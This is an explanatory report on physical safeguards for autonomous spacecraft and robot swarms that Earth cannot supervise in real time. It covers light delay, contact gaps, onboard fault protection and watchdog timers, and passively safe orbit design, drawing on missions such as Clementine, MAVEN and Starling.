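# Physical safeguards for autonomous spacecraft and robot swarms that humans cannot supervise in real time

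## Why can people on Earth not stop a distant swarm in time?

A swarm is a group of spacecraft or robots that coordinate among themselves to do one job. Space agencies want swarms because many small craft can measure a large region from many points at once, and because a mission with many members can continue after losing one. In July 2023 NASA launched Starling, four small satellites that tested this coordination in Earth orbit. NASA's next swarm, SunRISE, is six satellites the size of toaster ovens that will work as a single radio telescope. It will launch no earlier than mid-2027, according to *NASA’s SunRISE Mission Targets No Earlier Than Mid-2027 Launch* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's robotic missions. *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026) describes NASA's plan to send three small rovers to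 the Moon with one instruction, to work out among themselves how to explore a patch of ground.

Far from Earth, a swarm has to run mostly on its own software. That software will sometimes be wrong, and radio commands from the people who could correct it may take minutes or hours to arrive. Engineers can prepare for this with physical safeguards, which are limits set by the orbit, the propellant supply, the wiring or a small fixed circuit that hold no matter what the main software does.

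Larger swarms are even harder to supervise because more pairs of craft could collide. A group of n craft contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so Starling has 6 and SunRISE will have 15. *Swarm-Based Space Exploration*, by Hinchey, Sterritt and colleagues, describes a NASA concept called ANTS that would release 1,000 tiny craft into the asteroid belt, creating 499,500 pairs.

### Light delay

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The light delay, which is the time a signal takes to travel one way between Earth and the machine, is 1.3 seconds for the Moon and about 4 hours for Neptune. For Mars it varies between about 3 and 22 minutes as the two planets orbit the Sun. The Australian Space Academy gives 3 to 21 minutes for Mars and NASA gives 4 to 24, although NASA's own distances (35 and 250 million miles) work out to 3.1 and 22.4 minutes at the speed of light.

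Controllers therefore always see events after they happen. For this reason, mission teams track both when an event happens at the spacecraft and when its signal reaches Earth, as ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* explains. When the Curiosity rover landed on Mars in 2012, the two times were more than 13 minutes apart. A Mars landing takes about seven minutes, so by the time controllers could learn that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the ground for more than six minutes, whether or not it had landed safely.

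Even a slow collision can happen before Earth can prevent it. Suppose two members of a swarm at Mars are 100 metres apart and drift straight towards each other at 5 centimetres per second, far below walking pace. They will collide in 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. If one of them warns Earth immediately, the warning and the reply together take between 6 and 44 minutes to travel, depending on the distance to Mars. When Mars is nearest, engineers have about 27 minutes to understand the problem, agree on a manoeuvre and send it, and the craft need part of that time to move apart. When Mars is farthest, even an instant reply arrives 11 minutes after the collision. Such a reply arrives in time only if Mars is less than 300 million kilometres away, twice the distance from Earth to the Sun, which light takes 1,000 seconds to cover.

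The same sum for other places shows how much room a swarm would need merely to wait for a reply:

| Place | Light delay | Warning and reply | Distance closed meanwhile at 5 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 13 centimetres |
| Mars, nearest | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 18 metres |
| Mars, farthest | 22 minutes | 44 minutes | 132 metres |
| Jupiter | 33 to 53 minutes | 66 to 106 minutes | about 200 to 320 metres |
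| Neptune | 4 hours | 8 hours | 1.4 kilometres |

These are rough estimates, because craft in orbit do not drift in straight lines. They also leave out the time people need to think.

de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support*, turn the round trip into a score for how much a mission must do alone. If τ is the round trip in seconds, the score is log₁₀(τ + 1) / 5, capped at 1. A satellite in low Earth orbit scores 0.06, a Mars landing with a round trip of 840 seconds scores 0.585, and a mission at Saturn, with 9,521 seconds, scores 0.796. For safety the formula has a serious gap, since it contains the delay and nothing about how fast trouble develops. A fault that takes weeks to do damage at Saturn can wait for Earth. A thruster valve stuck open in lunar orbit may not. The useful comparison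 is between the round trip plus human thinking time and the time left before harm, which is the comparison in the example of the two drifting craft.

### Gaps in contact

All of this assumes that a link exists. Often none does.

One reason is that antenna time is scarce. NASA talks to distant craft through the Deep Space Network, a set of giant dishes in California, Spain and Australia. The network serves more than 40 spacecraft, and a scheduling team divides antenna time among them. Physics Today's *The Deep Space Network* reports that demand exceeds supply by up to 40 percent, and that NASA's inspector general expects the excess to reach 50 percent by the 2030s. A new 34-metre dish in California began work on 3 August 2026, according to NASA (2026). But the 70-metre dish at the same site has been out of service since an accident in September 2025, and NASA does not expect it back until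 October 2028. NASA says its other antennas have covered every tracking need in the meantime. Still, a swarm of a hundred craft cannot count on having a dish for each one, so a craft in trouble may have to wait for its slot.

Planets and moons can also block contact, and a spacecraft can get into fatal trouble during the gap. On 6 December 2025, MAVEN, a $582 million NASA orbiter, passed behind Mars on schedule with every subsystem working normally. The network picked up no signal when it was due to reappear. NASA (2026) later found a fragment of telemetry in recorded radio data showing that the craft was spinning unusually fast and was in safe mode, a simple state in which a spacecraft protects itself and waits for instructions. The spin had kept the batteries from recovering, and they drained. Engineers tried to reset the computer from Earth, CBS News reported, but NASA gave up on the orbiter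 in June 2026. The root cause was still unknown then, so nobody can say whether a controller with an instant link would have saved it.

The Sun's hot outer atmosphere also disturbs radio signals about every two years, when Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth. Engineers stop sending commands during this alignment, called solar conjunction, because spacecraft "could act on a corrupted command", as Roy Gladden, manager of the Mars Relay Network, explained in JPL's *What's Mars Solar Conjunction, and Why Does It Matter?* (2019). The pause ran from 28 August to 7 September in 2019 and, according to JPL's *NASA’s Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* (2023), from 11 to 25 November in 2023. The most recent conjunction, from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026 (Scientific American, 2026), fell in the middle of the search for MAVEN.

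In a calculation by de Curtò and colleagues, a Mars link fails during conjunction at 64 kilobits per second but works with a comfortable margin at 4 kilobits per second. The lower rate does not shorten the light delay, however, and the mission still relies on each command arriving intact.

Swarms can avoid the wait for instructions from Earth by making decisions on board, and every swarm mission does some of this, but they then depend on their software to choose correctly. de Curtò and colleagues gave ten spacecraft emergencies to three open-weight language models, and the best model chose correctly 80 percent of the time. Newer models may well do better, but the test ran through a cloud service, so it provides little evidence of how well models would work on hardware that could survive in space. Ordinary software is hard to verify too. Hinchey and colleagues point out that a swarm as autonomous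 as ANTS would need a prohibitive amount of testing, and that if its members learn as they go, traditional development methods cannot fully predict how the group will behave.

### What a swarm can damage

Collision is the most direct harm. The ANTS planners expected to lose 60 to 70 percent of their spacecraft, mostly to collisions with each other or with asteroids, because solar sails would give the craft little ability to steer. The planners could accept these losses because the swarm would have a thousand craft.

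A swarm can also ruin itself without touching anything, by using up its propellant. Each manoeuvre changes a craft's velocity by an amount called delta-v, measured in metres per second, and a craft with ordinary thrusters uses propellant to make that change. A program that keeps correcting an error that does not exist can empty the tanks in an afternoon, and nobody today can refuel a swarm at Mars.

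The usual argument for swarms, that the group can survive losing individual members, fails when every member shares the same defect. If six craft each have a one-in-ten chance of failing independently, the chance that all six fail is one in a million. But if all six run the same program, and there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that it contains a defect that will disable any craft running it, the chance of losing all six is at least one in a hundred, ten thousand times higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and adding more copies of the same craft does not reduce the risk.

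Some failures harm people outside the mission. A craft that crashes on Mars or on an icy moon such as Europa may carry Earth microbes to a place where scientists hope to look for native life, and no later mission can undo that. A swarm can also hit other operators' spacecraft or leave debris in an orbit they use. A mission team may choose to risk its own hardware, as the ANTS planners did, but that does not entitle it to risk a protected world or another operator's satellite.

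### Three ways in which software fails

A *fault* is an unintended mistake that may have been there since launch. NASA's Lunar Trailblazer, a small orbiter meant to map water on the Moon, left Earth on 26 February 2025, and its controllers lost the signal the next day. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) describes a sign error in a fixed value that safe mode used to aim the solar arrays. The error turned them away from the Sun. At the same time, a voltage alarm kept going off falsely because its threshold was too low, and the automatic responses to it made matters worse. A power specialist had corrected the threshold before launch, but the new figure never reached the software. The project never ran a full test of the arrays with the final software, which should have caught the sign error.

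The board judged that the team could have recovered from any single problem, given enough time. Light delay had little to do with the loss, since signals took barely a second to reach the craft. The location of the mistakes matters more for a swarm. The manufacturer's reviewers identified five direct causes, all in the flight software (the changeable programs on the main computer) and its stored command sequences. NASA's board agreed and added a wrongly configured radio. Several of the mistakes were in the routines that should have rescued the spacecraft.

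In a *bad update*, people on Earth send a new program, a table of settings or a single command that contains an error to a spacecraft whose software was working. Operators cannot give up updates, because an update is often the only repair they can make. Members of a swarm can also pass software to one another. When one Starling satellite lost its radio link to the ground, NASA's team kept it useful by sending it commands and software updates through a neighbour. A faulty program could spread by the same route to every member, including those that no ground antenna was tracking.

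In a *compromise*, an attacker takes control of a member's software, perhaps with a stolen key, a forged command or tampered code from a supplier. A broken sensor may produce nonsense that neighbours can notice, but an attacker can choose plausible false positions, report perfect health to Earth, and wait for solar conjunction before acting. The attacker may even send conflicting information to different members. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, a failure in which a member may behave in any way. Methods that cope well with random breakdowns can fail badly against Byzantine faults.

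### From sensor to thruster

Software can cause physical damage only by moving something. When a spacecraft manoeuvres near a neighbour, a sensor measures the distance between them. The flight software uses this distance to estimate where both are heading, then selects a manoeuvre and issues a command. Electronics turn the command into a current that opens a valve, and the thruster fires. The thruster is an actuator, a part that acts on the physical world, like a motor or a robot arm. An error at any of these steps can cause a collision. If the distance reading is false, even flawless software can steer the craft into its neighbour, and a valve that jams open can keep the thruster firing after the software has commanded it to close.

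Mission designers can add physical safeguards at several points. They can choose orbits in which craft stay apart for a stated time without firing their thrusters. They can put a small fixed circuit between the computer and the thruster valve that cuts the current after a set number of seconds per hour. They can fit a smaller tank or a weaker thruster to limit the delta-v that any command can produce. They can also give a checking circuit its own sensor, so that one false reading does not affect both it and the computer.

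Each of these safeguards has drawbacks, and none is enough alone. A circuit that blocks a wrong burn can also block a burn that would have prevented a crash. A cap on propellant conserves propellant and keeps the craft from going far, but it does little to protect a neighbour 100 metres away. In the Mars example, a closing speed of 5 centimetres per second was enough for a collision, so a craft limited to 1 metre per second of delta-v could still set up that approach twenty times. Protecting a close neighbour requires a suitable orbit or a check on the direction of each burn.

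In this report, the "physical layer" in "physical-layer safety" means orbits, tanks, wires and circuits. Network engineers use the same term for the lowest level of a communication system, the radio waves or cables that carry the bits. Protecting the radio link is worthwhile, but it does not limit what a craft can do once its own software has gone wrong.

Hardware limits can also fail, even with people right next to the machine, as happened with the damaged 70-metre dish in California. An electrical problem made its control system misreport how far the antenna had turned, according to NASA (2026). On 16 September 2025, while the dish was tracking a spacecraft, its limit-stops tripped several times. While looking for the reason, operators inadvertently bypassed software and hardware safeguards, and the antenna rotated too far, straining its cables and breaking water lines. When they saw flooding,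 they tried to park the dish as a precaution, which drove it further in the wrong direction. An earlier, undocumented incident had already disabled the last mechanical safeguard, a hydraulic limit system, and investigators could not establish how long it had gone without an adequate test.

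## How does a single spacecraft protect itself when Earth cannot answer?

A spacecraft that cannot wait for instructions has to carry its own emergency procedures, which engineers call fault protection. These consist of monitors that check the craft's condition and prepared responses to failures. Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, advises engineers to automate a response only where action by controllers would be too late or impractical. One of her examples is Cassini, which orbited Saturn. If a valve in its propellant system had failed to close after a pressure increase, the tanks could have reached a catastrophic pressure before the first bad reading got to Earth, more than an hour later.

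Parker Solar Probe cannot contact the ground during many of its close passes of the Sun. Its engineers relied heavily on a failure modes and effects analysis, according to *Reliability Engineering and Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (2019). They listed the ways each component could fail, worked out what each failure would do to the spacecraft and the mission, and rated how severe it would be.

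### From a bad reading to safe mode

Fault protection starts with a monitor, a small program that compares a measurement, such as a temperature or a voltage, with a fixed limit. Sensors are noisy, so many monitors request a response only when the count of consecutive readings beyond the limit passes a set number. Engineers call this a persistence filter.

Suppose a sensor gives one false reading in every hundred, and a monitor checks it once a second. If the monitor reacted to single readings, it would raise 864 false alarms a day. If it waits for five bad readings in a row, and the errors are independent, it will raise one about every 300 years. Waiting delays the response by five seconds, which can matter when another spacecraft is nearby. A 1-newton thruster stuck open on a 100-kilogram craft adds 1 centimetre per second of speed every second. After five seconds, the craft has gained 5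 centimetres per second, the closing speed in the earlier example of two craft colliding at Mars. Waiting for repeated readings also doesn't help if the alarm limit itself is wrong, as it was for the voltage alarm on Lunar Trailblazer.

Once the monitor has confirmed a fault, a response runs. If a subsystem can recover without disturbing any other, its own fault protection handles the fault. Otherwise, the system-wide fault protection does. Morgan describes the response to a short circuit in one of Cassini's three nuclear generators. The power subsystem detects that the voltage has stayed too low for too long. It isolates all three generators, switches off everything inessential, restores a steady voltage and turns the essential equipment back on, including the main computer. The computer then reads the power subsystem's warning flags, reconnects the two healthy generators and puts the craft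 into safe mode. The power subsystem has to act first because the main computer may have lost power.

Safe mode is the general response to faults that people must diagnose. On a typical JPL spacecraft, it cancels the current command sequence, switches off nonessential equipment, turns the craft so that its temperature stays safe, and sets up a radio link through a low-gain antenna, which needs less precise pointing. Safe mode does not guarantee survival, as the loss of MAVEN showed.

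These responses suit broken parts better than bad software. Morgan writes that designers assume only one fault happens at a time and treat further alarms during a response as symptoms of the first fault. Projects usually don't require fault protection to cover design errors, operators' mistakes or sabotage, although designers may cover them where practical. Most of the software faults, bad updates and security compromises that could threaten a swarm fall under those exclusions.

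### Timers, spares and commands that bypass the computer

JPL usually runs system-wide fault protection on the main computer, so the protection can fail if that computer freezes. A watchdog timer guards against this. It is a counter, preferably in separate hardware, that the software must reset at regular intervals. If the software hangs, the count runs out and the timer restarts the computer.

Ganssle (2011) argues in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* that a watchdog circuit needs its own clock and that no program should be able to change its settings. A crashed program can keep executing instructions. Ganssle once saw this happen with an industrial gauge that contained a strong radioactive source. When the program crashed, the watchdog correctly closed a lead shutter over the source, but the crashed program then caused the watchdog to reopen the shutter while a company executive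 had his head in the path of the beam. Some watchdogs accept a reset signal only within a narrow window of time, which a runaway program is unlikely to hit by accident.

A command-loss timer protects a spacecraft that can no longer receive commands from Earth, perhaps because its receiver has failed or somebody has switched it off by mistake. Every command from Earth resets the timer, usually to several days. If it reaches zero, the software treats the silence as a fault on board and tries one configuration after another. Cassini would first enter safe mode, point its main antenna at the Sun (because Earth always appears near the Sun from Saturn) and wait 15 hours for a command. It would then swap radio parts, waiting five to seven hours between attempts, and finally switch to its second main computer. JPL designs most fault responses to disable themselves after their last step, so that a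 false alarm cannot make them run for ever. The command-loss response is the exception and repeats until a command gets through.

Spare units such as Cassini's second computer work well when a part wears out, but a common-cause failure can disable both the main unit and the spare. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, an unneeded routine left over from Ariane 4 received a number too large for it to handle. Cheng and Smith of the Aerospace Corporation write in *Learning from Other People's Mistakes* (2007) that the rocket's designers had assumed every such error meant broken hardware. The system therefore shut down the active controller and switched to the backup. The backup immediately hit the same error and shut down as well, and the rocket destroyed itself.

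Engineers can also let a few vital commands, such as restarting a computer, bypass the flight software. Normally the radio receiver passes commands to this software, which interprets them. For the vital few, a small decoding circuit can recognise the pattern of bits and operate the switch directly. These commands work even when the software has frozen, but only if the receiver has power and the signal can reach it. Controllers of NASA's IMAGE satellite lost that option when radiation tripped the circuit breaker on its only transponder, the unit that receives and sends radio signals. Because of a design flaw, the breaker's status still showed as on, so the fault-management software did not reset it. With the receiver off, the satellite could not pick up a rescue command from the ground.

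### How Clementine lost its asteroid

The US Defense Department launched Clementine, a small spacecraft, in January 1994 with scientific support from NASA. Clementine mapped the Moon for 71 days and then left for a flyby of the asteroid Geographos. It failed on 7 May, at 14:39 Universal Time according to NASA, and never made the flyby.

Ganssle gives the most detailed account of Clementine's failure. The main computer hit an arithmetic error of a kind it had handled some 3,000 times before, but this time the data reaching Earth turned to nonsense and then froze. Controllers spent 20 minutes sending software resets, which had no effect, before sending a hardware reset, which worked and closed the thruster valves. By then Clementine was spinning at 80 revolutions per minute and had almost no fuel left. Its designers had worried about runaway thrusters and had written a time limit for them,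 but the limit was a program on the same computer and froze too.

Light delay played almost no part, because Clementine had left lunar orbit only days earlier and signals took seconds at most. Controllers had already used the hardware reset about 16 times on this mission, but it could not help once the fuel was gone.

The official accounts confirm the software failure and the empty tank. The National Academies, which reviewed the mission in 1997, attributed the cancelled flyby to a software error that used up all the gas for controlling the craft's orientation. The National Academies' *Mission Implementation* adds that the project launched Clementine before its software was complete, that the computer had crashed many times and that the operations team was exhausted. Sorensen, who managed the lunar part of the mission, and Spudis call the event "an onboard failure" in *The Clementine mission*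 (2005).

The claim about the unused watchdog is harder to establish. The closest official evidence is NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing (1995)* (1997), an entry in the agency's collection of lessons from past missions. Its abstract describes a spacecraft whose thrusters kept firing after the intended shutdown time. The project had planned an independent watchdog timer but lacked the resources to build it, and a software upload had left out a patch for a defective countdown timer. The abstract does not name the spacecraft, but it is very probably Clementine, because Cheng and Smith report that Clementine's team had prepared patches and not uploaded them.

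Ganssle gives a slightly different account. He writes that the processor had a built-in watchdog, and that the project left it unused over the lead software designer's objections. Both versions could be true, since a watchdog inside the processor and an independent one are separate devices. But the official evidence supports only the version in which nobody built an independent watchdog, and the designer's objections come from Ganssle's account. Ganssle also reports that the software team later doubted whether a simple watchdog would have caught this failure.

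The engineers of NEAR, a NASA spacecraft that went to the asteroid Eros, drew a narrower lesson from Clementine and put the time limit on thruster firing into hardware. Cheng and Smith write that when NEAR's computer later crashed, its thrusters fired thousands of times, but the timer cut off each firing at once and the spacecraft survived. *The NEAR Rendezvous* gives a more mixed account of what seems to be the same episode, an aborted engine burn in 1998. The script that should have handled the abort was missing a command, and the spacecraft lost its proper orientation. Fault protection worked as intended and kept the battery from draining completely, but it may have made the long recovery worse. The hardware timer limited the damage from each firing without anyone having to foresee the missing command.

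### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Safe mode is a fail-safe design, meaning that after a failure the system stops in a state that should do no harm, like a railway signal that turns red when it breaks. A fail-operational system, such as an airliner that can fly on after losing an engine, keeps doing its job after a failure, usually by switching to a spare.

A fail-safe design needs a harmless state to stop in. A spacecraft coasting between planets usually has one, because it can point its solar panels at the Sun and wait for weeks. It has no such state during orbit insertion, when its engine must slow it enough for a planet's gravity to capture it. If fault protection ended the burn halfway, the craft could fly past the planet and never return. A lander is even less able to stop safely during its descent. NASA lost Mars Polar Lander in 1999 when its descent engine shut down too early,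 a failure that Cheng and Smith trace to an omission in the lander's engineering requirements.

For these reasons, Morgan writes, finishing a critical event takes priority over the spacecraft's safety. Controllers can disable monitors that would be inappropriate during the event. If a fault still interrupts the stored commands, they pause until the fault response finishes and then resume, whereas an ordinary sequence stays cancelled. This protection is expensive because the mission needs a spare that can take over in time and will not fail for the same reason as the original.

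A swarm has more moments when stopping a manoeuvre could be dangerous than a single spacecraft does. A craft passing close to a neighbour may need to finish its burn as urgently as a lander does. Whether it can safely stop depends on where the other craft are and what they are about to do, which a monitor cannot determine from its own craft's voltages and temperatures alone.

### Why safe mode is not enough for a swarm

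A craft in safe mode keeps moving. At 1 centimetre per second relative to a neighbour, it would drift about 540 metres during the 15-hour pause in Cassini's command-loss response. Entering safe mode can also change the drift, because the thrusters that turn the craft towards the Sun may push it slightly off course, and sunlight presses differently on solar panels at a new angle.

Cancelling the current commands can itself be dangerous. Suppose two members of a swarm are exchanging places. If the first goes into safe mode halfway through moving out, it abandons the rest of its manoeuvre while the second continues towards a place that is still occupied.

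When one craft in a swarm stops, its neighbours have to learn of it quickly. Safe mode can make this harder because it may switch off the radio that links them. Members could send one another a regular signal and treat silence as a warning, but silence could also mean a blocked antenna or a failed receiver on the listening craft. If members signal every 10 seconds and react after six missed signals, they lose a minute, but if they react after one, ordinary interference will make them waste propellant dodging a healthy neighbour. Several members dodging at once may also cross each other's paths. Mission designers can reduce the need for quick reactions by choosing orbits that keep the craft apart without thrusters, a property called passive safety.

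Large swarms will have to treat safe mode as routine. Suppose each member enters it twice a year and takes five days to recover. A single craft is then unavailable less than 3 percent of the time. In a swarm of nine, at least one member is unavailable about 22 percent of the time, and in a swarm of a thousand, an average of 27 are in safe mode at any moment.

That calculation leaves out common-cause failures. A solar storm could disrupt every spacecraft in the swarm, and a calendar error in shared software could put them all into safe mode in the same second. No healthy craft would then be left to relay messages or move out of the way, and the whole swarm would need Deep Space Network time at once.

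Fault protection copied from single spacecraft could spread a failure through a swarm. For example, eight healthy spacecraft might receive all their commands through one hub, and each might have a five-day command-loss timer. If the hub spent a week in safe mode, all eight timers would run out, and the spacecraft would enter safe mode and start swapping radios that still worked.

NASA's planned HelioSwarm mission will have one hub and eight smaller satellites, flying tens to thousands of kilometres apart to study turbulence in the solar wind. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (2026) describes how the company Qualtech Systems tested a fault-analysis tool on early design information for the mission. Engineers often add fault management only after designing the normal system, and the company wanted to integrate the two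 from the start. It modelled the main subsystems of all nine craft, including power, propulsion, attitude control, computing and communications, and linked them to the mission's requirements. The tool then turned this design model into a model of failures.

The tool produced two kinds of analysis from the model. One starts with a failed part and traces its effects up to the mission, as Parker Solar Probe's engineers did. The other, a fault tree, starts with an unwanted outcome and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Designers can use the results to see whether the craft could detect and diagnose a fault. The tool's output also included suggested changes, such as better sensor positions. This was all design analysis, done before any flight. NASA does not describe checking what the other eight craft would do if one entered safe mode, or what would happen if all nine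 did.

A fault tree could include those cases, but even a small share of common-cause failures would change its result. Suppose a craft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering safe mode on a collision course during a close pass, and its neighbour then has a 1 in 50 chance of failing to move away. The chance of a collision is 1 in 50,000 if the two failures are independent, but about 1 in 8,500 if one in ten of those safe modes has a cause that also disables the neighbour.

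## Can orbits be chosen so that a silent swarm does not collide?

A silent swarm can rely only on passive safety, which means that its orbits keep the craft apart without thrusters. This protection is temporary because uneven gravity, sunlight, thin air and any leaking gas gradually change the orbits.

Guffanti and D'Amico (2022), in *Passively-Safe and Robust Multi-Agent Optimal Control with Application to Distributed Space Systems*, distinguish passive safety from two other ways of avoiding collisions. In a reactive approach, the craft compute new paths after something has failed. In a proactive approach, every craft always has an escape manoeuvre it could fly even with weakened thrusters. They write that a real mission may need all three, but that the reactive and proactive approaches fail if a craft cannot replan or steer. Such failures are increasingly common in small satellites built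 from cheap commercial parts, which can enter safe mode without warning.

### Why distance along the track is hard to predict

Engineers describe a neighbouring craft's position by how far it is above or below (radial), ahead or behind (along-track), and to the left or right (cross-track). Small radial and cross-track errors mostly repeat from one orbit to the next, but along-track errors accumulate, because a craft in a slightly larger orbit takes longer to go round and falls further behind each time.

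If one craft's average height is greater than another's by d, it falls behind by 3πd, or about 9.4 times d, on every orbit. In low Earth orbit, where a satellite goes round 15 times a day, a 1-metre difference produces a drift of about 140 metres a day. A thruster error can cause the same kind of drift. A burn that adds 1 millimetre per second too much along the track raises the average height by about 1.8 metres, and the position error then grows by 17 metres per orbit. At that rate, the gap between two craft flying in single file 1 kilometre apart could close in four days.

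### Separating the craft in the other two directions

In the 1980s, operators of geostationary satellites, which have to share crowded positions above the equator, worked out how to keep them apart without relying on the along-track gap. *Safe Switching of the GRACE Formation Using an Eccentricity/Inclination Vector Separation* (Kirschner, Montenbruck and D'Amico) proposed this method for two satellites that flew about 200 kilometres apart and had to swap places, passing close to each other on the way. *Proximity Operations of Formation Flying Spacecraft using an Eccentricity/Inclination Vector Separation* (D'Amico and Montenbruck, 2004) applied it to satellites that fly close together and work as a single large antenna.

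The method uses relative orbital elements, six numbers that describe how one orbit differs from another. Two of them are the difference in average height and the average gap along the track. The other four form two vectors, or arrows, each with a length and a direction:

- The relative eccentricity vector, δe, describes the difference in the shape of the two orbits. It makes one craft rise above the other and sink below it once per orbit.
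- The relative inclination vector, δi, describes the difference in the tilt of the two orbits. It makes one craft swing to the left and right of the other once per orbit.

For nearly circular orbits of equal average height, the offsets are

radial = −a·δe·cos(u − φ)

cross-track = a·δi·sin(u − ψ)

Here a is the average distance from the planet's centre, u is the angle the craft has travelled around its orbit, and φ and ψ are the directions of the two vectors. The radial offset varies between plus and minus a·δe, and the cross-track offset between plus and minus a·δi. If the vectors are parallel (φ = ψ), each offset is largest when the other is zero. The same is true if they point in exactly opposite directions.

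The table gives the distance between two example craft with a radial swing of 300 metres and a cross-track swing of 200 metres, ignoring any gap along the track.

| Angle from the point where the cross-track offset is zero | Parallel vectors | Perpendicular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 300 m | 0 m |
| 45° | 255 m | 255 m |
| 90° | 200 m | 361 m |

With parallel vectors, the craft never come closer than 200 metres, even if nobody knows which of them is ahead. If the vectors are perpendicular, both offsets fall to zero at the same time twice per orbit, and only the unreliable along-track gap can prevent a collision. The two designs can have swings of the same size and use nearly the same amount of propellant.

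Guffanti and D'Amico list four missions in low Earth orbit on which space agencies have used the method: GRACE, TanDEM-X, PRISMA and BIROS. These were the first two-satellite formations to rely on it, so they are good evidence that it works for pairs near Earth, but weaker evidence for large swarms or missions far from Earth.

### What wears the separation away

The formulas assume nearly circular orbits, small separations and little difference in average height. Real forces slowly undermine these assumptions, at very different speeds.

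Unequal air drag does little harm at first. Suppose drag slows one craft more than the other by 20 billionths of a metre per second, every second. After ten days in low Earth orbit, their along-track positions would be about 22 kilometres from where the operators expected. But their average heights would differ by only 32 metres, and in the example the closest distance across the track would fall from 200 metres to 198. Unequal sunlight pressure, by contrast, mainly changes the shapes of the orbits, so it alters δe directly.

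Earth's equatorial bulge is a greater threat to this pair. It turns the relative eccentricity vector by about 3.3 degrees a day for satellites 575 kilometres up in a near-polar orbit. If both orbits have the same tilt to the equator, the inclination vector stays still. The two vectors will then be 30 degrees apart after nine days, and the closest distance between the satellites will have fallen to 161 metres. It will be 86 metres after 18 days. After 27 days the vectors will be perpendicular and the protection will be gone. Operators can restore the protection with small burns, but a silent craft cannot make them.

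A leaking thruster produces a weak thrust that nobody can switch off. Miller, Adams and colleagues report in *Starling CubeSat Swarm Technology Demonstration Flight Results* that a propellant leak lowered one Starling satellite's orbit and left it more than 3,000 kilometres from the others, months before the swarm moved into passively safe orbits. A leak could just as easily push a craft towards its neighbours.

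Strongly elliptical orbits need different formulas. In the版本 derived by Guffanti and D'Amico, clearance is smallest at the point nearest the planet, so a pair with enough room there has enough room throughout the orbit. *Unified Relative Orbital Element Framework for Eccentric Formation Flying* (2026) compares an earlier way of designing such formations with a new one. In the worst cases, the earlier design let craft enter the forbidden zone around a neighbour at every eccentricity tested. The new design kept them out because it reserves some of the clearance for errors in average height.

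### Planning for many craft

A whole swarm can use parallel vectors if all its members' vectors lie along the same two lines, because the differences between any two members' vectors are then parallel too. But the swarm quickly takes up more space as craft are added. If nine craft need 200 metres between neighbours in both directions, the outermost two will swing 1,600 metres above and below each other.

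The swarm also has to move between safe arrangements, and a craft may fail partway. To make a transfer passively safe, a planner has to check how each craft would drift if it lost control at any point along the way. Two craft may also fail at different times. In a simulated transfer of three spacecraft with 24 possible failure times, Guffanti and D'Amico had to impose 1,728 conditions, compared with 72 for ordinary collision avoidance.

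The main contribution is to check only the closest distance that a craft will reach while drifting after a failure. The planner calculates this distance from the craft's orbital elements at the moment of failure. For VISORS, a telescope divided between two small satellites, this reduced the number of conditions from more than 18,000 to 25. Solving the problem once took 0.27 seconds instead of 33 on a 4-gigahertz computer.

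The three-craft simulation shows why ordinary collision avoidance is not enough. The ordinary plan and the passively safe plan both kept the craft at least the required 100 metres apart while everything worked. But when two craft lost control at different times under the ordinary plan, they drifted to within 57.6 metres of each other. The passively safe plan kept every pair at least 109 metres apart for at least one orbit, or 10.7 hours, after any combination of failures. It used 0.275 metres per second of delta-v for the whole swarm, 2 percent more than the ordinary plan.

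Unlike that simulation, the VISORS simulation included navigation and thruster errors, with a typical error of 5 percent in the size of each burn. Its planner kept the two satellites at least 3 metres apart for two orbits after a failure. This required a velocity change of 0.27 metres per second, compared with 0.253 for a plan without the safety requirement. Large burns produced the most uncertainty about where a craft would drift next, so the planner left more room after them.

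Two orbits of VISORS last 3.2 hours, while Cassini could spend 15 hours waiting for a single command. A distant swarm would need a guarantee against collision that covers the longest silence its operators expect, and the longer that silence, the more uncertainty the planner has to allow for.

Planning still depends on software. A program with a wrong value for a craft's mass or position could produce an unsafe plan that appears safe. But controllers can check a plan on other computers before any craft moves, which they cannot do with a decision made during an emergency.

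### Asteroids and the Moon

Small asteroids have lumpy gravity that turns the eccentricity vector much faster than Earth's bulge does. Lippe and D'Amico (2020) simulated swarms around a body resembling Eros in *Spacecraft Swarm Dynamics and Control About Asteroids*. At 70 kilometres from the body's centre, the vectors turned too quickly for a close formation with parallel vectors, so Lippe and D'Amico placed that swarm at 90 kilometres.

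There, three simulated craft stayed at least 107 metres apart for 100 orbits, or 293 days, and the two that manoeuvred used less than 8 centimetres per second of delta-v each. However, the craft corrected their orbits about every six days, and the simulation did not include a thruster failure, so the result does not show how long a silent swarm would remain safe. By the end of the simulations, sunlight and gravity had stretched the main orbit to an eccentricity of 0.17, which made the formulas for near-circular orbits less accurate.

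Lippe and D'Amico also tried a denser arrangement of five craft, which gives cameras more varied views. It kept the craft at least 206 metres apart, twice the required distance. But it is the less safe of the two designs if the craft go silent, because it depends on controlling the gap between them along the track, and a single missed manoeuvre creates a risk of collision.

In some orbits near the Moon, both the Moon and Earth pull strongly on spacecraft, so their relative motion does not follow the simple ellipses of the vector method. *Long-Duration Station-Keeping Strategy for Cislunar Spacecraft Formations* (2025) states that no known formula guarantees passive safety for formations in this region, and proposes an active filter on manoeuvres instead.

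*Safe and Optimal N-Spacecraft Swarm Reconfiguration in Non-Keplerian Cislunar Orbits* (Takubo, Manuel and colleagues, 2025) offers an approximate substitute. In a simplified model of the gravity, a craft can stay on the surface of a tube around its neighbour's orbit while the neighbour flies inside, so the two do not meet. Takubo and colleagues compared a plan that keeps close to such surfaces with one that calculates each possible drift for one orbit, about 6.6 days. Both plans kept a craft outside a zone extending 200 metres ahead of and behind its neighbour and 95 metres in the other directions.

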